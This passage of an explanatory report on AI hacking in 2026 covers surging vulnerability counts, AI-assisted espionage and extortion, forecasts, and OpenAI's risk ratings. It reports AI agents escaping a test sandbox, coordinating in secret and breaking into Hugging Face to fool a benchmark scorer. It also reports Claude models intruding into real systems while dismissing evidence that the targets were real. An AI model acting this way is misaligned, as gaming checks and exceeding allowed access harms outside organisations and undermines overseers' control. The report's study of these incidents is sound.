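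Microsoft's figures rose even faster. The company fixed a record 206 flaws in its June update and 622 in July. In October it fixed more than 1,400, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That was more than its previous record for a whole year, 1,261 in 2020. The November update fixed another 1,093 and brought the total for 2026 above 5,100, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month. The company credits AI for much of the increase.

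AI is probably the main cause of the wider surge too. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching was behind "a majority of what we're seeing". Glasswing's visible contribution is small, since VulnCheck traced only 442 of the year's CVE entries (about 0.5%) to Anthropic, although that count misses flaws that partners fixed without crediting the company. Most of the increase therefore comes from many other people and companies using AI tools.

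### What a count of flaws measures

A rise in recorded flaws can come from better tools, more people searching, or more thorough record-keeping. Figures from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, help to partly separate these causes. Flaw reports there quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The number of people reporting flaws and the number of projects they searched both more than doubled, so reports per person less than doubled. Part of that increase could come from people moving on to projects that nobody had searched carefully before, where flaws are easier to find. But AI may also have made it possible for so many new people to take part, so the growth in reporters may not be a separate cause.

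Record-keeping also raises the total. GitHub and VulnCheck have both added old flaws that the catalogue had missed, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. Organisations that assign CVE numbers have also been clearing backlogs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The total was rising before AI could have had much effect, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* dates an earlier acceleration to October 2022. However, the forecast of 66,000 reported by Help Net Security already allowed for AI and these other causes, and the actual total was about 50% above it with seven weeks of the year left.

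Microsoft's monthly figures are also a poor measure of AI ability. They rose almost sevenfold between June and October, while a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would have slightly less than doubled. Microsoft had introduced MDASH, its own AI system for finding flaws, in May, so the rise could largely reflect wider use of a new tool on code that had accumulated flaws for decades. The count could also fall later as fewer of those old flaws remain, even if the models keep improving.

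These totals are also a poor measure of exploitation. Maintainers will fix suspicious code whether or not anyone could turn it into a working attack, and the ExploitBench results showed that models may trigger a flaw without being able to exploit it.

### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws newly identified as exploited in the first half of the year. That was 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The figure was still about 1.4% in November.

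The 1.4% compares two different groups of flaws, so it isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw published in 2026. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year, and attackers may begin using many of this year's flaws in 2027 or later. When the total doubles, a steady percentage also means twice as many exploited flaws.

VulnCheck counted roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). If AI had already given large numbers of attackers a way to exploit new flaws, that number should have risen. But the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of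 exploitation as well as discovery.

VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall rate. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that the comparison came early, because Glasswing began only in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May. As of November, attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity presents this as a reason to doubt that those flaws are dangerous. But Glasswing aims to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so the number would also be low if the programme were succeeding.

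The public record mostly shows what defenders can find, because all these figures leave out flaws that attackers find and keep secret. An attacker who discovers a zero-day with AI has no reason to report it, so the flaw enters the record only if someone detects the attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used as zero-days, and warns that its count may not include every case.

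### What defenders can do with this

A security team can't treat every new flaw as urgent when one supplier publishes more than 1,000 a month. By October 2026, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws that year, while the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities had gained 26 Microsoft flaws. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra recommends fixing those 26 first. That order is sensible, but a flaw joins the list only after attackers have used it on someone. Attackers had exploited about 23% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list by the day those flaws were published. For systems that face the internet, installing updates promptly is safer than waiting for evidence of attacks.

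AI-written fixes for security flaws are not yet dependable. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet at the password-manager company 1Password, tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could repair six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models seldom blocked every way to attack a flaw without changing how the software behaved. Some fixes passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six flaws were unusually complex, so AI may do better on simpler ones, but a skilled engineer still has to review the result.

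More money for checking and repair would probably help more than another large scan. KIberblick runs a small AI search and checks each finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This is much easier at KIberblick's scale than at Anthropic's. About 4,450 of the flaws Anthropic has reported remain unfixed, and this backlog is a growing risk. Some are false alarms, but attackers can now search the same public code for the real ones using open-weight models close to Mythos Preview in ability.

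## Recorded attacks and incidents involving AI

Attackers rarely explain how they got into a system, so most public evidence about AI in real attacks comes from the companies that run the models. These companies can see what customers do with a model and what their own AI agents do in tests. They have disclosed attacks by people who used AI, and break-ins that AI agents carried out without being told to. In the attacks by people, AI did more of the work in 2026 than in mid-2025. However, the public record can't show how fast such attacks are growing or how much harm AI has added.

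### People who used AI to attack

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described the first widely reported case. A hacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to steal data and extort the owners. The operation hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, according to The Japan Times (2025). Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic later said that people had still directed the operation closely.

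In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

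Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The figure is therefore a share of activity, and the remaining 10 to 20% may have included the decisions that determined whether the attacks succeeded. Claude's reports also contained exaggerated and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check everything. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

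Critics objected mainly that nobody outside Anthropic could check its account. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own systems. AI CERTs, a certification company, mentions researchers who urged caution because there was so little independent validation. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attacks, has an entry for the campaign that lists the group's link to China as "likely". The entry repeats Anthropic's main figures, so it isn't a second source for them.

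According to a critique reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the attackers were less sophisticated than Anthropic suggested, since what Anthropic called manipulation of Claude was ordinary jailbreaking, the common practice of wording prompts to get a model to do things it would normally refuse. If that is right, the case is more worrying, because many more people could do the same.

The best-documented cases of 2026 also come from Anthropic. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest espionage case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose targets and methods were consistent with Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. This case is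 better corroborated than the one from November 2025 because Microsoft had separately described part of the operation in July.

Anthropic also found criminals whom it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. The criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and gained access to an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. In one theft, they collected login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

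CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a lone activist who targeted European political parties and a Chinese-speaking operation, partly run by undergraduates, that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic describes these as its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The 832 accounts it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. About two thirds of them were used to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Some of these tools may never have been used against anyone, so the number of banned accounts is not a count of attacks.

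### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. About 700 joined the attack. The report attributed most of the activity to an unreleased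 internal model and roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

After reading the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that most of them had attacked another company to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's, had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Some of their tasks were impossible, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. The agents could already produce correct-looking answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check.

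Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Platformer notes that METR's search found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human. The 700 attackers were a small minority of all the agents OpenAI launched, but most of the others never found the message board, so they never had to choose whether to join.

This is the most closely studied incident on record, but METR's investigation had narrow limits. OpenAI chose the period and the questions, and it could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigation did not cover how far the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period METR studied. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as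 often unreliable. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, but METR did not see or check that account beforehand.

### What the later searches found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 test runs where Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

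The models exploited basic weaknesses. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

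Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test setup and to Claude's belief that everything was simulated. By September it had concluded that Claude tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and was reckless in pursuing its task. When researchers re-ran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model often carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The agents' stated motives at Hugging Face may be similarly unreliable, because METR also relied heavily on what the agents had written.

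On August 4, AISI reported further cases from its own testing of Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

OpenAI's own review uncovered an older break-in. On June 18, one of its agents had entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent reached four government systems. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late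 email*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed a group of milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and obtaining data that was behind a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in its four earlier incidents.

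### Why incident counts make a poor growth curve

The dates of the main break-ins by AI agents show how far a count depends on when people look.

| Break-in | Happened | Public by |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September 9 |
| Three other Claude models | From April | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | September 24 |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 |

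The incidents took place over about seven months, but none was disclosed in the first half of 2026, and they then became public in quick succession. The Hugging Face attack was the last to happen but the first to become public, and it prompted the searches that uncovered the others. Without those searches, the incidents might never have been discovered, since the first two organisations Anthropic reached about its July cases had not noticed anything.

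Counts of misuse have the same weakness. If Anthropic gets better at spotting attackers, it will ban more accounts even if the number of attackers stays the same. The opposite error is also likely, because attackers may move to open-weight models as those improve, and developers' counts could then fall while attacks increase.

Developers also decide what to publish. They may keep an incident quiet because it can bring lawsuits and angry governments, or report misuse because doing so can advertise how powerful a model is. One social media user quoted by The National (2026) complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". Outside investigators also feel some of this pressure. METR acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editing and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

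Attribution is even harder, because incident responders can often see what an intruder took but not whether a person or a model chose each step. Anthropic argues that a sophisticated attack is no longer evidence of a well-funded group, because AI gives lone attackers similar abilities. Even when AI was clearly involved, the attack might have happened without it. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large data thefts, so a theft by its affiliates is not necessarily additional harm caused by AI.

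There is no obvious unit to count. The Hugging Face case could be counted as one incident or 700. The figures for the three best-known misuse campaigns aren't directly comparable, because one counts 17 actual victims, while the other two, about 30 and more than 20 organisations, include some that were only targeted. Together they appear to show no growth, but another operation in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure took data from thousands of organisations through a single software supplier, and including it would show a sharp rise.

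The largest problem is the denominator, the number of occasions on which an incident could have happened. For misuse, nobody knows how many attackers use AI or how often they try. Anthropic's searches are a rare case where the number of runs is known, and the results show how much the choice matters:

- Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500.
- Seven break-ins in 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million.
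- Nine runs in 43, from AISI's test of Mythos 5, is about one in five.

The 481 million transcripts include much work unrelated to hacking, and AISI counted other actions besides break-ins, so none of the three rates applies to every situation. The AISI figure is the most relevant to a capable model with internet access and a hacking task, and the least relevant to ordinary use.

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, wrote after the July disclosures that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". More cases have appeared since, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These cases show that the problem affects more than one developer. To measure how fast incidents are increasing, companies would need to record every incident by the same rules, along with the number of runs they checked. METR has asked them to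 start logging incidents systematically.

### Fast-growing ability and limited recorded harm

Between August 2025 and September 2026, a time horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would have grown almost sevenfold. Recorded incidents show no comparable rise in harm, and VulnCheck's count of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed about the same.

The recorded harm is also far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in losses that OpenAI's framework counts as severe. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion had received the highest ransom demand, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than one ten-thousandth of that threshold. This total excludes the cost of repairs and stolen data, but those costs would have to be enormous to reach it.

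One explanation is that attackers need time to get access to a new model, learn to use it and build tools around it, and defenders then need time to notice the attacks. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in September, the attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or Fable. Open-weight models comparable to Mythos 5 became available for download only in November, so there has been little time for attacks using them to be reported publicly.

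The spread of the 2025 espionage group's methods gives a rough idea of the delay. Anthropic detected that campaign in September 2025, and within a year it had seen criminals, a lone activist and another state-linked operator work in much the same way. If Mythos-level ability spreads at a similar speed, many of its effects would appear in 2027.

The other explanation is that real attacks involve obstacles that tests leave out. A benchmark ends when the model gets the answer, but a criminal still has to turn stolen data into money without getting caught. People may be monitoring a real network, and a provider can close the attacker's account during the attack. The attacker also has no automatic scorer to check the model's claims. Models can improve on benchmarks for a long time without removing any of these obstacles.

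The need for human work also limits the gain from AI. If people still do 10 to 20% of the work, as in the November 2025 case, the same team can run at most five to ten times as many operations, however fast the AI does the rest. Severe harm also depends on attackers wanting to cause it. Most of the criminals in the record wanted money, and the spies wanted information.

The unauthorised break-ins help distinguish between these explanations, because developers' agents use the newest models long before attackers can. Those agents got into real organisations without anyone planning an attack, and in Anthropic's cases they needed only basic techniques. Ordinary systems are therefore often easier to break into than the hardened targets used in some tests. This supports delay as the main reason the newest models are missing from the misuse record.

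Obstacles better explain the limited harm from models that attackers already have. Getting in is only one step, and the recorded break-ins by AI agents show little about whether a model could turn access into lasting damage or profit. But some obstacles are weakening. In 2025 attackers had to check Claude's work constantly because its results were unreliable, while in one of the 2026 thefts AI agents did nearly everything. Attacks with models at the level of Mythos 5 would better test both explanations, if someone detects them and can identify which model the attackers used.

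## Forecasts of AI hacking ability and how they fared

Forecasts show whether the growth in AI hacking ability surprised people who were following it closely. Few forecasts about hacking can be checked fairly, because that requires a precise question, a deadline and an outcome. In the best-documented case, forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking benchmark but were more accurate about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating. The recorded evidence so far does not fully support official warnings that AI would bring more attacks.

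### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to predict how AI would progress in 2025. It received responses from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% of the forecasters had professional or academic experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, so if anything, a group like this should overestimate progress.

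It underestimated progress in hacking. The median forecast for the best score on Cybench, the set of 40 competition puzzles, was 62% by the end of 2025. The actual best score was 82%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 puzzles that Anthropic ran.

About half of the 20-point miss may come from a starting figure that was too low. AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's testing institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given a forecast of 72% if added to 45%.

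Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents wrote and suggests two reasons why the forecasts missed. Some respondents called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. This second group misjudged how companies behave, so part of the error was unrelated to how fast the models improved.

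The survey's other numerical questions put the Cybench result in context.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; the reference solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
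| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters did not generally underestimate the pace of change. They overestimated progress on software repairs, where some had argued that developers train their models specifically for the test, and they expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. Cybench was their largest miss on any benchmark. Even so, 70% of the 130 respondents who gave a usable 80% range for Cybench had the true score inside it, compared with 87% for software repairs and 58% for revenue.

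Individual forecasters' records differ from the median. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on "pretty much every benchmark" except FrontierMath. Staff at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, did especially well on Cybench, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But the three named staff members each overestimated progress on either software repairs or AI research tasks. They may therefore have done well on Cybench because they expected fast progress everywhere, not because they had special insight into hacking.

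### The same questions on forecasting platforms

AI Digest's questions also ran on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, and on Manifold, where users bet on outcomes. In early 2025, eight forecasters on Metaculus put the best Cybench score at 70.3%, which was closer than the survey median but still too low. The latest estimate in Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, almost exactly the actual score. Users could keep changing their predictions as new scores came out, so the latest estimate is little evidence of foresight.

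In Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, traders spread their odds over the whole scale, with 20% on the band that contained the result, 42% on higher scores and 38% on lower ones. The most popular band was too high, but the median fell in the correct band. The groups forecasting on these platforms were small, and some of their members may also have answered the survey, so the platforms add less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests.

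### Predicting OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would report a model at Medium or above for cybersecurity by the end of 2025. Medium was the second of four levels in OpenAI's framework at the time, below the level at which released models needed safeguards. The median respondent put the chance at 60%, and the eight Metaculus forecasters put it at 85%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Deep Research agent had already reached Medium.

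Respondents correctly thought a rise more likely than not, but one outcome can't show whether 60% was too low. A 90% forecast would have given that outcome only one and a half times the probability. For OpenAI's other ratings, respondents gave a 65% chance of a rise for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Together the three medians imply one or two rises, and AI Digest eventually recorded all three. This suggests that forecasters somewhat underestimated how soon OpenAI would raise its ratings too, but the three ratings came from one company in one year, so they are hardly independent.

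Scoring these questions was also less clear-cut than scoring a benchmark. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion as a category, so nobody could score the persuasion question. In May, AI Digest expected to leave the biological and chemical question unresolved for a similar reason, but it was later counted as a yes. Excluding that question leaves two rises out of two, which forecasters already considered more likely than not.

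### The NCSC's assessment to 2027

On May 7, 2025, the NCSC published a forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It uses a standard government scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase, such as roughly 25 to 35% for "unlikely". Some of the forecast's judgements can already be checked provisionally.

The NCSC judged the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. No published case clearly shows criminals or spies running such an attack. But nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and both Astra models solved Zero Energy on their own, although they started inside the network. The NCSC's forecast was probably too slow if "development" means that the ability exists, but it still stands if the word means use by attackers. Either way, one such event would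 not refute the forecast, because it allowed about a 30% chance of one.

**Who benefits.** The NCSC expected that in the near term only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations, which now looks too cautious. Anthropic's 2026 cases included a lone activist and undergraduates, and Mishcon de Reya reads Anthropic's records as evidence that AI lets low-skilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. The NCSC did foresee wider access, judging it highly likely that more groups would gain AI hacking tools.

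**Speed of exploitation.** The NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. VulnCheck's median has fallen since 2025, which is consistent with that forecast, but its figures can't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

**Volume of attacks.** The NCSC also considered it highly likely that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by 2027. The available evidence does not yet confirm this forecast. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials described a surge in the number of flaws found but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026) reports that the NCSC's annual review counted 1,831 reported attacks in the year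 to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant. Those totals include attacks with no AI involved, so they can't show whether AI increased the number. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and missing updates, as the NCSC had expected.

In January 2024, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025. As far as the public record shows, this was correct, since the first widely reported case dates from August 2025. The NCSC also expected AI to give even the most capable states only "minimal uplift" over two years in lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). That was probably too low, because the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work fell within those two years, although few of the intrusions succeeded.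 The NCSC had assumed no major breakthrough in AI and warned that one could change its conclusions.

### Expert forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's views from May and June 2026 on the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. Those losses came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure.

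| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

None of these forecasts can be checked yet, but they can be compared with past growth. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach roughly $85 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expects even with rapid AI progress. The experts seem to expect growth in losses to slow. That could be sensible, because three years is a short record and fast growth rarely lasts, or it could reflect the same reluctance to extrapolate that made the Cybench forecasts less accurate. The outcome will be a poor test of views on hacking ability, because the total includes fraud and many experts expected deception to drive the increase.

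The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens at all, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. Cyberattacks were among the causes forecasters mentioned most often.

### Ability, verdicts and harm

A forecaster could predict one of these outcomes well and another badly, because they depend on different things. One good result from any developer, using whatever scaffold and token budget works best, is enough to set a benchmark record. The record never falls, and it can rise quickly when several companies are trying to beat it.

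To predict a verdict, a forecaster also has to guess which tests the company will run, how it will interpret an ambiguous result, and whether its framework will still have the same levels by the deadline. Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they know about their own upcoming models, as OpenAI did when it predicted that its models would soon reach High.

For harm to be recorded, someone with access to a capable model must want to cause damage, a victim's defences must fail, and somebody must notice and report it. Defenders use the same models, so greater ability can reduce harm for a while. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* argues that the most capable models had so far mainly improved security, probably because developers restricted access to them and defenders used them to find and fix flaws. Someone who correctly predicted the growth in ability but assumed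 harm would grow at the same rate would have overestimated harm.

The record fits that pattern. Forecasters clearly underestimated how fast AI would improve on the one hacking benchmark with a good survey, and they may have expected OpenAI's verdicts slightly too late. Professional testers also underestimated ability. AISI had to shorten its estimated doubling time, and two models then exceeded the revised trend. On harm, the NCSC expected more attacks, and if that forecast has been wrong so far, it was too early.

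### How much a few outcomes can teach

Only two of the survey's questions were about hacking, and each had only one outcome to test its forecasts against, even with hundreds of answers. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 in January 2026 instead of November 2025, the median forecast might have looked much more accurate. It would take roughly thirty independent questions to show that events forecasters rate at 60% happen 80% of the time. The Cybench miss is a reason to give some extra weight to fast progress in hacking, but it doesn't justify adding 20 percentage points to every future forecast.

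Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic had already released both models, so forecasters who had expected governments to step in soon got no credit for the suspension.

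The NCSC now considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast is specific enough to check, provided investigators can tell whether AI was involved. The NCSC also expects China and Russia to use AI "routinely" in cyber operations by then, which is much harder to check.

AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on January 25, included a question on the doubling time of METR's software time horizon. That horizon has grown about as fast as the hacking horizon. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave slightly better than even odds that the doubling time would be less than four months. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected slower growth. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, their median forecast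 was that METR's longest 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. METR's current tasks can reliably measure horizons only up to 16 hours, so there may be no reliable measurement to confirm the forecast if it is right.

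## OpenAI's judgements from 2025 to 2026

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its best hacking model was below High, the level at which a released model needs special safeguards. Less than ten months later it judged that another model had reached Critical, the top level of its framework. OpenAI moved to High as a precaution, and some of the score changes it based that decision on were very small. It had much stronger evidence for Critical, although an outside tester's results only partly supported that judgement.

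### What High and Critical mean

The definitions come from the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published on April 15, 2025. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many cyberattacks people can carry out, and OpenAI gives two examples. A model is Critical if it meets either of two more demanding conditions.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws | Automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real attacks | Finds zero-days and builds working exploits of every severity level in many hardened, critical systems, with no human intervention |
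| Whole attacks | Automates complete attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Devises and carries out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, starting from only a broad goal |
| Feared result | Many more attacks of familiar kinds | A new kind of threat "with no ready precedent" |
| Safeguards | Strict security for the model; protection against misuse before release; protection against harmful actions by the model itself before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development as well; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must be |

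OpenAI also worried that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. That would make it harder for OpenAI to track every other danger its models pose.

In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described High differently than in its framework. It wrote that a High model could either develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. The zero-day criterion is stricter than the framework's definition of High and close to its definition of Critical. The criterion about help is looser, because a model can help with an intrusion without automating it.

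### The verdicts in order

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) placed that model below the High threshold but predicted that models would cross it "in the near future". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) then reported that OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could be High. A month after the first system card, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) placed GPT-5.2-Codex below High too and repeated the prediction.

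| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High |
| December 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, because OpenAI could not rule it out |
| May 5, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Treated as High |
| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical not ruled out |
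| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical |
| By December 1, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical |

The last row comes from AISI, which described OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra when it published the Zero Energy results.

OpenAI soon began treating models other than its most advanced ones as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) applied the label to a quick everyday model three months after GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) then applied it to Luna, the fastest and cheapest of three new models. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with updated versions of Sol and Luna, again treating both as High, and gave free ChatGPT users a new default model too. By then, the label did little to distinguish OpenAI's models from one another.

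### Why GPT-5.3-Codex counted as High

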